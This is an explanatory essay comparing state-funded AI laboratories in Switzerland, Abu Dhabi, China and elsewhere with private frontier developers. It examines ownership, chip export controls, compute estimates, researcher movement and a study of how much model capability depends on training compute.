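# Why state-funded AI laboratories trail private frontier developers

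## What counts as a state-funded laboratory, and what "trailing" means

A state-funded AI laboratory is a research organization that trains AI models mainly on public money and answers to a government or a public body. Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, China, the European Union and the United States all fund such laboratories. None of these laboratories leads the field. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

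The private lead is fairly recent. According to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, universities produced the largest number of notable machine-learning models every year until 2014. In 2023 industry produced 51, universities 15 and governments two.

Explanations for the gap include a shortage of chips, slow purchasing, capped salaries, academic incentives, a lack of paying customers and political interference. A government could remove some of these obstacles by spending more and waiving its own rules, but others might remain even in a laboratory with unlimited money. A government considering founding a laboratory to compete with the leading companies, or taking over one of them, needs to know which obstacles it could remove.

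### How a large model is made

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as short pieces called tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, the first long stage, the model processes trillions of tokens. After each batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the tokens that followed and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant.

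Post-training covers the later stages that turn this raw model into a useful assistant or agent. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss public model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team first continued pre-training the previous year's Apertus models, adding images and audio to the text. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. After that, the team used pairs of answers, one better than the other, to train the model toward the better kind. A switchable "thinking" mode, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, raises the smaller model's mathematics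 scores by up to 20 points. A laboratory can therefore fall behind in post-training even if its pre-training was sound.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training a standard model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, and doubling both quadruples the compute. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones, so they need less. Post-training and the experiments before the final run require additional compute.

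Laboratories also differ in what they release. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and run or adapt it. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and training recipe, so outsiders can study how its makers built it. Apertus is one of the few large examples. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

### Who leads in December 2026

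The frontier is the capability level of the few strongest AI models at a given date. Researchers usually measure it by combining many tests into one score. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis maintains an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models lead a separate index run by the research institute Epoch AI.

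The best open-weight models come from private Chinese companies. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October around mostly private test questions, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Fully open models, according to Xu and colleagues, "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". A public laboratory that commits to full openness therefore competes in the weakest of these groups.

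### Four properties behind one phrase

"State-funded" runs together four things that can vary independently, and most explanations of the gap concern only one of them.

The simplest test of whether a laboratory is state-funded is who pays for it. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research program behind Apertus, began in December 2023 with a grant of 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal technical universities and research institutes. It also received more than ten million hours of processor time on Alps, the supercomputer of the national computing centre CSCS. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* gives an allocation of that size for 2025 to 2028. Much of the support is therefore processor time, which a laboratory cannot use to pay salaries.

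Funding a laboratory is different from having the power to appoint its leadership, choose its projects and decide what to release. Professors from the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL sit on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, while the computing centre that supplies the machine has an observer. Funding and control are closer together in Abu Dhabi. Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* describes the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, as the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council. The emirate's government set up that council, which says in its profile for the STS forum, an international science-policy meeting, that it sets Abu Dhabi's priorities in advanced technology.

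In a Chinese company, investors' voting power can be unrelated to how much they invested. WireScreen's ownership study *Built and Owned* (2026) traces only 0.28% of DeepSeek's Chinese operating company to the state, through a national AI fund. Yet on the reported terms of a June 2026 financing round, that is the only outside stake with a vote. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6% and kept control. DeepSeek is a private developer by any reasonable test, and counting its state shareholders would reveal little about who runs it.

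The rules a laboratory follows on pay and purchasing depend more on who employs the staff and does the buying than on where the money comes from. For example, contractors operate most American national laboratories. The federal government owns the site and the supercomputers, while a university or company runs the laboratory under contract and employs the staff on its own terms. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago depends on federal money, but its scientists are not federal civil servants or paid on the civil-service scale. The Department of Energy still has a say over what the contractor can charge for salaries. Low government pay can therefore help explain why a laboratory trails only if government pay rules apply to its staff.

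The last consideration is the laboratory's mandate, the job its founders gave it. TII's mandate covers far more than language models. ATRC's *Our Structure* lists ten research centers at the institute, including ones for cryptography, propulsion and biotechnology, and a single center for both AI and "digital science".

The following comparison sorts seven public organizations and one private developer by these properties. MBZUAI is Abu Dhabi's university for artificial intelligence. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of European universities, companies and supercomputing centres that trains language models on the European Union's shared supercomputers.

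| Organization | Who pays | Who holds the votes | Whose pay and purchasing rules | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | ETH Domain; computing time from CSCS | Professors of ETH Zurich and EPFL | The universities', under federal law | Open models for research, teaching and public use |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | Advanced Technology Research Council | The institute's own, under the council | Applied research in ten fields; sovereign capability |
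| MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi government | Board of trustees under a senior Abu Dhabi official | The university's own | Teaching and research in AI |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Mainly public bodies in Beijing | The academy's council, with city backing | Those for "new-type" institutes, looser than the civil service's | Basic research, open models and tools |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly the city of Shanghai | Leadership that answers to public authorities | Those for "new-type" institutes | Basic research, open models, AI for science |
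| OpenEuroLLM | European Union and its partners | The consortium's partners | Each partner's own, plus EU grant rules | Open models for Europe's languages, in line with EU law |
| Argonne National Laboratory | US Department of Energy | The department, through its contract | The contractor's, within federal limits | Science for the department's missions |
| DeepSeek (private) | Founder's hedge fund; outside investors | Liang Wenfeng | The company's own | Building general AI |

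The laboratories in Abu Dhabi and China publish little about what they pay, so their legal form is only a rough guide to practice. Even so, the seven public laboratories in the table do not all share a single arrangement. Only some have civil-service constraints, and scientists steer one while a government council steers another. If they all trail, a cause that applies to only two or three of them cannot be the whole explanation. Their mandates have more in common, since none of them, as summarized here, requires the laboratory to build the strongest model in the world.

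### How far behind, and behind at what

Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it appeared in September 2025 (Swissinfo, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). This is one practitioner's judgment, though Artificialy works extensively with Apertus and has no obvious reason to disparage it.

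Two years is a long time at the present pace of progress. Epoch AI's index puts old and new models on one scale. On that index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before. The top score in September 2025 was 150, for OpenAI's GPT-5, up from 126 two years earlier, for GPT-4. If Magnolfi is right that Apertus started two years behind, it started about 24 points behind. Epoch AI's data contain no score for Apertus itself, so this figure is only a conversion of Magnolfi's estimate.

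Direct scores exist for some earlier state-funded models. TII's Falcon-180B, from September 2023, scores 111.7, and InternLM-20B, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners released the same month, scores almost exactly the same. GPT-4, though half a year older, scores more than 14 points higher, well outside the margins of error for Falcon and GPT-4. The frontier has since reached the 160s. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives a score of 166 for a model that newer ones have already overtaken.

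Whether such a gap counts as failure depends on the laboratory's mandate. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", says Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The team wants to supply a transparent base that others can build on. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), similarly describes Apertus as a scientific project that also trains specialists, and says that comparing it with ChatGPT misses the point. By these standards, Apertus has had some success. Artificialy often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's national languages, and AI Singapore, a public program, adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because it needed to know exactly what data the model had been trained on.

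Abu Dhabi's models do well on other measures. Falcon H1 came first in a 2026 index of "sovereign" language models by the market-research firm Counterpoint, and MBZUAI's K2 Think V2 was also near the top, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Counterpoint gave credit for government-led ownership, development from scratch, depth in the local language and mass use, such as Falcon's use in Abu Dhabi's public-services app. A model can do well on all four criteria without being near the frontier. When TII launched the Arabic version of Falcon H1 in January 2026, it compared its largest model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and claimed to beat both on an Arabic leaderboard. Those two models were more than a year old by then, and scored at least 26 points below the leading model at the time on Epoch AI's general index.

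Having a different goal only partly excuses Apertus. The Swiss team was not competing with OpenAI, but it did have a narrower competitive aim, which it has only partly met. Xu and colleagues write that Apertus exists to close the gap between fully open models and open-weight ones. Its smaller version now follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight models. But Swissinfo notes from the team's own benchmarks that the 70-billion-parameter version remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for a city information service, had not yet used it in any client project.

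A laboratory may also have a modest goal because it has a modest budget. SATW calls the comparison with competitors beside the point, but concedes in the same passage that they spent disproportionately more. Professors who know they will never get a hundred thousand chips have good reason to choose a mission that doesn't need them, and to say afterward that they wanted it all along. Official statements of purpose therefore can't establish whether a laboratory would have chosen the same goal with more money. Whether it pursues the frontier or spends the money on more languages and students when its budget suddenly grows would be better evidence.

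### Contingent and persistent causes

The causes of trailing can be sorted into contingent and persistent ones. A state could remove a contingent cause with more money or an exemption from its own rules, while a persistent cause would remain even after the state had done both. People who blame budgets hold, in effect, that all the important causes are contingent, whereas those who think government is inherently unsuited to this work believe that at least one major cause is persistent.

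A cause can be contingent even when it is hard to remove. A shortage of chips is contingent because a hundredfold increase in a laboratory's budget would cure it, even if a parliament is very unlikely to vote for one. The label applies to causes rather than laboratories, since one laboratory may trail for several reasons at once, some of each class, and removing one may only expose the next.

The test case for this sorting is a nationalized frontier laboratory, meaning one that a government controls and that is meant to build the strongest models. No government has yet run one with enough money and exemptions, so the evidence has to come from partial comparisons. There are also two versions of the idea, and the difference between them matters.

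In a takeover, the state assumes control of an existing frontier laboratory, including its researchers, computing clusters, customers and unfinished models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a range of state control, after compulsory reporting, government say over releases, and development inside secure facilities. A seized laboratory starts at the frontier, so the risk is that its researchers leave or its progress slows under state control. The essay raises this risk about China, where a seized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

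A newly founded laboratory has a budget and no existing staff to lose, but it must recruit a team, secure chips, and find users whose requests would show where its models fail. Those users matter because of feedback loops, in which better models bring in users, money or research help that improve the next models. A private leader already has such loops running when the public laboratory opens. A cause can therefore matter little after a takeover but a lot in a new laboratory, or the reverse, so a claim about "nationalization" is hard to assess unless it specifies which is meant.

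A salary cap shows how the sorting works. Suppose a law forbids public bodies to pay anyone more than $250,000 a year, and a frontier company offers a good researcher $1 million. The proposed explanation is that the public laboratory cannot match the offer, so the researcher goes to the company and the laboratory's models are worse as a result. If the legislature exempted the laboratory and gave it the money to match, and the researcher then accepted, the cap would have been the obstacle, and a contingent one.

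Suppose instead that the researcher still declines. Stanford HAI's brief suggests that one likely reason is a lack of computing power, since it finds that leading researchers gravitate to organizations with enough for their experiments. This is a separate cause, which could be tested by buying the chips and repeating the offer. If the researcher turns down the same salary and the same chips because a ministry would have to approve each experiment, the approval rule is a contingent cause, like the cap, provided the ministry could give up that power and still be in control. Otherwise, the cause is persistent.

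The exemption also has to last. Newspapers may publish the million-dollar salaries, and the next legislature may bring the cap back. The cap would still be contingent, because legislators can vote to lift it at any time. But no budget would remove voters' anger at such salaries, and the laboratory would face that anger under either version of nationalization.

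## Is state funding the cause? Comparisons in China and the United Arab Emirates

The three companies at the frontier are all private and American, while most of the public laboratories that trail them are in Europe, the Gulf or China. The gap could therefore come from ownership or from American advantages in building large models, such as the country's investors, cloud companies and supply of chips.

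Private developers in Europe have also fallen behind, which gives some reason to doubt that state funding is the cause. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that the German press often called the country's answer to OpenAI, announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023. Within a year it had stopped trying to compete on large general models and turned to software that helps companies and public agencies use AI. Stability AI in London released the popular image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and then ran short of cash. Its founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that summer. Mistral AI in Paris still trains large models but has never led the field.

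No ministry ran any of these companies, so private ownership is clearly not enough to reach the frontier. But public ownership could still be a disadvantage, because one factor could hold back every developer in Europe while another holds back the public ones in particular. Separating the two requires a country where both public and private developers are trying to reach the frontier.

The United States is a poor place to test whether state funding is the cause, because its national laboratories have scientific missions and don't try to build the strongest general model. China is a better place because it has several strong private developers and some well-funded public laboratories. Both recruit from the same universities and operate under the same government.

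### China: the same chip limits for everyone

Washington has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best international ones. The strongest Chinese models therefore still depend largely on Nvidia hardware that developers access through partners abroad. The newspaper To Vima reports that researchers at Alibaba and Z.AI, two leading private developers, often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to their peers at OpenAI and Google. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that chips, more than people, were the most critical gap with American companies.

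Developers in China with enough money can still buy chips, though far fewer than the same money would buy in most other countries. During the four months of DeepSeek's latest fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information.

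The export limits explain much of why Chinese companies trail American ones, but they can't explain why some Chinese developers are ahead of others unless they restrict the public laboratories more. They may do so, since in March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before sending it American technology. However, WireScreen notes that Z.AI, until recently known as Zhipu, was under American restrictions before the academy was. Z.AI has still stayed close to the frontier. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3, which it says matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. Being on the list is therefore a handicap, but it doesn't prevent a laboratory from competing with the leading developers.

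### What 6,000 registry filings show

Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to file generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 of these records, updated to November 2025. One set lists models and the organizations that built or deployed them. A second lists functions, such as generating video or speech, that the leading developers have registered.

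Private companies have dominated both model development and deployment in every year of the data. State-affiliated organizations have become more active but remain secondary. The most active are large state enterprises, with seven models from the computer maker Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Universities and public institutes also file models, mostly for narrow purposes. Tongji University's civil engineers built CivilGPT for their discipline, and a government information center in Guangxi built a model for legal coordination with Southeast Asia. Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the few public institutions in the registry with a general-purpose model. State bodies mostly deploy chatbots, including five medical assistants at public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks.

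Qian gives three caveats about the registry. It records a family of models once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together count as one entry, the same as CivilGPT. It leaves out military research, companies' internal systems and anything sold only abroad. Approval usually takes two to five months, so the recorded dates are late. Local governments also pay companies for filing, which inflates the number of entries.

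The registry also probably undercounts state-funded laboratories, because it covers services offered to the public. An institute that posts a model for other scientists to download, without running a chatbot on it, may not need to file. The registry is therefore a good guide to which developers are active in the Chinese market, but only weak evidence of which are best.

In China too, the best models come from private companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, a multimodal model for scientific work released in July 2025, on top of Alibaba's Qwen3. That was a sensible way to save computing time, but it left the most expensive part of the work to a private company.

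Private developers also lead state-funded laboratories within China, and American investors, customers and chips can't account for that lead.

### How private are the private companies?

One reply is that no large Chinese company is really private. If the state owns both the leading labs and the trailing ones, we can't use the comparison to test whether state funding is the cause.

WireScreen's ownership study, published in August 2026, covers five start-ups that build frontier models. It calculates look-through stakes by tracing each shareholder back to its own owners and multiplying the stakes along the way. If a city owns 40% of a fund and the fund owns 10% of a company, the city's look-through stake is 4%.

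| Start-up | Who controls it | Share traced to government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 bodies |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | No figure given |
| StepFun | New share register pending | Shanghai state funds invested in January 2026; size not yet traced |

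None of the five began as a state-owned company. State money came later, mostly through funds and partnerships. Moonshot stands out because none of its 18 government investors is among its 13 direct shareholders. The largest government investor, the national pension fund, holds 7.4% through intermediaries.

Except for MiniMax, the figures cover only the Chinese operating company, and several of these groups have had a parent company abroad whose shareholders don't appear in Chinese records. Even so, nearly a fifth of Moonshot's Chinese company is government-owned, and Moonshot still builds some of the strongest open-weight models in the world, so public money evidently doesn't stop a laboratory from doing good work.

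State funds may have bought into companies that were already doing well, so the companies' success doesn't show that public money helped. Companies also have some choice about accepting state investors. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but that companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

### Is DeepSeek partly state-owned?

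Graylin and colleagues also describe DeepSeek as "now partially state-owned", which was true in July only in the sense that any stake above zero is partial. The state's stake was 0.28%. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a round of about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion of that himself, while a national AI investment fund contributed slightly under 1 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The round valued the company at around 330 billion yuan, so the fund's money bought about 0.3% of it.

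The state's share has grown since then. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn, and 智东西 gives the share from state investors as 27%, up from 2% in June. Those are percentages of the money raised, which are easy to mistake for percentages of the company. The partnership that holds most of the new investors' money owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists what each partner contributed. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and vehicles linked to China Life, the investment bank CICC and the chipmaker SMIC add up to about 26.5% of the partnership. The state-linked share of DeepSeek held this way is then

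0.265 × 17.3% ≈ 4.6%

The national fund invested a similar sum again in the second round, and its two purchases add roughly 0.4%, bringing the total to about 5%, some eighteen times the August figure. This estimate is rough because it counts China Mobile and CITIC Securities as wholly public, although both have private shareholders, and leaves out any public money in the private funds that also took part.

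A five percent stake gives an investor little say. Investors in the second round have no votes, and among those who invested in June, only the national fund has them. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), Liang's stake fell to about 67.4%, which still leaves him in control. 杨 reports that some would-be investors asked for better terms and were told the terms were not negotiable, and that at least one state investor stayed out because its rules forbade investing through a structure like this. A government running DeepSeek would not have to accept such terms.

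The Chinese government can influence a Chinese company without owning shares in it. It licenses the company's products and could restrict its exports. Graylin and colleagues also think that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. Economists say an organization has a soft budget constraint when it behaves differently because it expects public money to rescue it if it fails. DeepSeek may have one now. But it released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, seventeen months before the state held any of its shares, so state ownership neither helped nor hindered R1's development.

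The same goes for Chinese AI more broadly, where public money is plentiful. Nearly half of all equity investment in China in the first half of 2026 went into AI, most of it from government-backed funds, according to figures in To Vima from an association of state-owned investors. Much of the state's support goes to companies that founders control. State funding is therefore too broad an explanation for why the public laboratories trail. Those laboratories are also alike in that public bodies set them up, appoint or approve their leaders, and give them a public mission.

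The private companies also have paying customers, more money to spend and a stated ambition to build general AI, and they may have ended up with better researchers. The Chinese comparison can't show which of these differences matters, though there is some historical evidence about the researchers.

### The Beijing Academy of AI and the people who built Wu Dao

The Beijing city government and China's science ministry backed the founding of the Beijing Academy of AI in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption*, writes that the academy has "long been hailed as the cradle of China's LLM research". In early 2021 the academy launched Wu Dao, the country's first large language model. The second version, released within months, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

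That number makes Wu Dao look more impressive than it was. Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it did not take ten times the computation. The academy also sponsored a model called BaGuaLu with 14.5 trillion parameters. *Trends in China's LLMs*, a review of the early Chinese models, used size as a rough proxy for performance, which was reasonable when larger models were reliably better but works badly across different designs. Still, in 2021 a public laboratory was doing some of the most ambitious language-model work in China, as were private companies such as Huawei.

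Several of the people behind Wu Dao now lead start-ups. The most important is Tang Jie, who directed the project. Tsinghua University identifies him as a computer science professor there and, at the time, the academy's vice director of academics. He also co-founded Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's, contributed to Wu Dao after finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua professor who led part of the project, co-founded ModelBest, a smaller developer, in 2022.

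Tang spun Zhipu out of his Tsinghua laboratory in 2019, two years before Wu Dao appeared, and for a while he ran a public project while building a private company. These dates don't fit an account of state employees quitting for the private sector. The government had made Tang's dual role possible in 2018, when it cleared the way for researchers at universities and state institutes to start companies and market their technology.

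The leading figures were not ordinary employees of the academy. Wu Dao drew on more than a hundred researchers from several universities, while the academy itself had only about a hundred employees even in 2023. It supplied computing power and coordination for people who worked elsewhere. When investors became willing to pay for large models, those people could take what they knew to companies they already owned or were about to found, and the academy had little power to keep them.

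The academy has since moved toward work that supports other developers. At its conference in June 2024, it released a suite of open-source models and training tools, including Emu 3, which handles images as well as text, and a new version of its BGE models. Jiang reports more than 47 million downloads of the academy's models, against 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3 series. The comparison is unfair because other software automatically downloads BGE models, which are small components that turn text into lists of numbers so that a search program can match a question to a document. Llama 3 was also only two months old. The academy's tools are plainly useful, but download counts don't measure its ability to build a leading chatbot.

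This history rules out one explanation of the Chinese pattern, that public laboratories never had the ambition or the people, because for a time the academy had both. It also makes the comparison between public and private laboratories harder to interpret, because some of the private companies' strength was once the academy's, and Chinese taxpayers paid for much of the research behind it. Tang had raised around $1.25 billion for Zhipu by the middle of 2025, and nobody knows how far the same group would have got with that money inside the academy. Researchers' preference for working outside public institutions may have as much to do with who makes the decisions as with pay.

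### The United Arab Emirates: plenty of money, fewer chips

If public laboratories trail only because their governments are stingy, a rich government ought to do better. Abu Dhabi is about as close to a test of this as the world offers. Its sovereign wealth funds manage well over a trillion dollars, and its rulers have treated AI as a national priority for years. (A rich treasury is not the same as a rich laboratory, of course, and the Technology Innovation Institute has nine other research centers to feed.)

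For a few months, the state funding seemed to work. In May 2023 the institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, which immediately took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, ran this ranking and put every open model, meaning one that anyone could download, through the same tests. The much larger Falcon-180B took first place in September. OpenAI's GPT-4 was already well ahead, but Hugging Face did not rank it because it was closed.

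By 2025 Falcon had fallen out of the top 500 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Its rank exaggerates the decline, because thousands of the entries were variants that users had made by adjusting the same few base models, and Hugging Face had switched to harder tests in June 2024. Falcon had still lost ground, because Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all released much stronger open models while the institute had released smaller ones. The largest Falcon 2 model had 11 billion parameters and the largest Falcon 3 model had 10 billion.

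The rule of thumb for training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, shows what happened. The institute trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest Falcon H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and saw about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (34 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The institute's 2025 flagship, Falcon H1, took about as much computation as its 2023 flagship, Falcon-180B. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had used ten times as much in 2024. The institute's engineers did well to make Falcon H1 a far better model than Falcon-180B with the same computation, but to stay at the frontier the institute would have had to spend much more.

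Abu Dhabi was spending much more on data centers and stakes in private AI developers. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser. In 2023 it helped build Jais, a model for Arabic and English, with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. It has continued to work on Arabic models, but its largest commitments are now to data centers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A year later G42 announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the first of which is for a project with OpenAI. MGX, an investment company that G42 helped found, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Like the Chinese state funds, Abu Dhabi has invested in private developers that were already ahead.

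MBZUAI's reasoning models have drawn the sharpest outside criticism. The university and G42 launched the first K2 Think in September 2025 and said that the 32-billion-parameter model could match far larger systems. Researchers at ETH Zurich examined the evaluation and found several problems. Some test questions had appeared in the training data. K2 Think got three tries at each question, with another model choosing the best answer, while its rivals got one. The comparison also understated some rivals' scores. In the Zurich group's own tests, K2 Think did worse than other open models of similar size. It was also built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, even though it had been billed as a national achievement.

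K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, fixes the last of these faults, because MBZUAI trained the underlying 70-billion-parameter model itself. The Zurich findings apply only to the first version.

For most of the period in which Falcon slipped, Abu Dhabi could not have quickly filled an Emirati data center with the best chips at any price, because the United States restricted their export. Washington began to require licenses for exports of Nvidia's best chips to parts of the Middle East in August 2023, just before Falcon-180B came out, and extended the requirement to the Emirates as a whole that October. Large approvals took two years. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Under the broader arrangement reported in May 2025, most of the chips going to the Emirates were for American companies operating there,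 and about a fifth were for G42.

The export rules are a real confound, but they explain less than they might seem to. They governed shipments of chips, not the renting of computers abroad, and the institute had trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. It could have tried to rent more. Perhaps it expected the US government to object, or had decided that small, efficient models suited its purposes better. Its public statements stress efficiency, but they are weak evidence of a preference for small models, because a laboratory short of chips would also stress efficiency.

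The Emirati case therefore shows that a rich and willing government is not enough to match private frontier developers. It doesn't show that public ownership was the obstacle, because the Emirates has no equally ambitious private developer to compare with its public ones. The country also has few local AI researchers and a small home market of around eleven million people.

The chip limits look less decisive when Abu Dhabi is compared with China. Chinese companies faced stricter controls for longer, yet their best models are only months behind the best American ones, according to industry leaders in both countries. Abu Dhabi's laboratories faced looser controls and fell further behind. The Chinese companies had private owners, but they also had a vast home market and decades of investment in universities like Tsinghua, neither of which Abu Dhabi could have acquired in three years.

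## Smaller compute budgets

The simplest explanation for why state-funded laboratories trail is that they have too few chips. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. At the frontier, a model's capability depends mainly on its training compute.
2. State-funded laboratories have far less training compute than the leading companies.
3. Therefore, state-funded laboratories trail.

If the argument is sound, state-funded laboratories trail mainly because of a circumstance that could change. The second premise is fairly easy to check with arithmetic, but the first is harder because the companies with the most chips also tend to have experienced researchers and good data, and any of these could explain why their models are better.

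### Does capability depend mainly on compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from the other influences. The three MIT researchers gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute with the usual rule of thumb and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

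ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

On the left, y is the score as a fraction, y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer, and the logarithm of those odds is the log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of about 2.9. Log-odds suit test scores because no model can score above 100%, so each point is harder to gain near the top.

On the right, β₀ is a constant and β measures how much the log-odds rise when training compute grows tenfold. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in and captures progress shared by the whole field, such as better published methods. The term ν depends on the developer and captures any steady advantage it has over small developers using the same compute in the same period, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

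The estimate for β is 0.79, so a model with a hundred times the compute of another from the same developer and period should have log-odds 2 × 0.79 = 1.58 higher. If the smaller model scores 50%, its odds are 1 to 1. The larger model's odds are then e^1.58, or about 4.85 to 1, which is a score of 4.85 / 5.85 ≈ 83%.

At the frontier, compute has a much larger effect than the other factors. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, an improvement of 2.5 in log-odds. In the study's data, compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone predicts an improvement of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse for its size than the equation predicts. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later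 one's to compute, which they round to 80–90%.

Compute matters less away from the frontier. It explains only 32% of the variation among all 809 models, and some developers get far more from it than others. Raising ten to the power of a developer's ν divided by β gives how many times as much compute a small developer would need to match its results. This factor is about 61 for Nvidia, 60 for Microsoft, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Some of the highest values are probably too high. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by trimming a larger one and retraining it, and the study's compute figure for Minitron is so low that it seems to cover only the retraining. The study gives no separate estimate for any state-funded laboratory.

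### How far to trust the 80–90% figure

Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard, where 770 models are versions of just 211 base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Compute also appears to have a weaker effect among the larger models from major developers, which matter most for this argument. For these models, β is 0.47 instead of 0.79, so a hundredfold increase in compute takes a score from 50% to about 72%.

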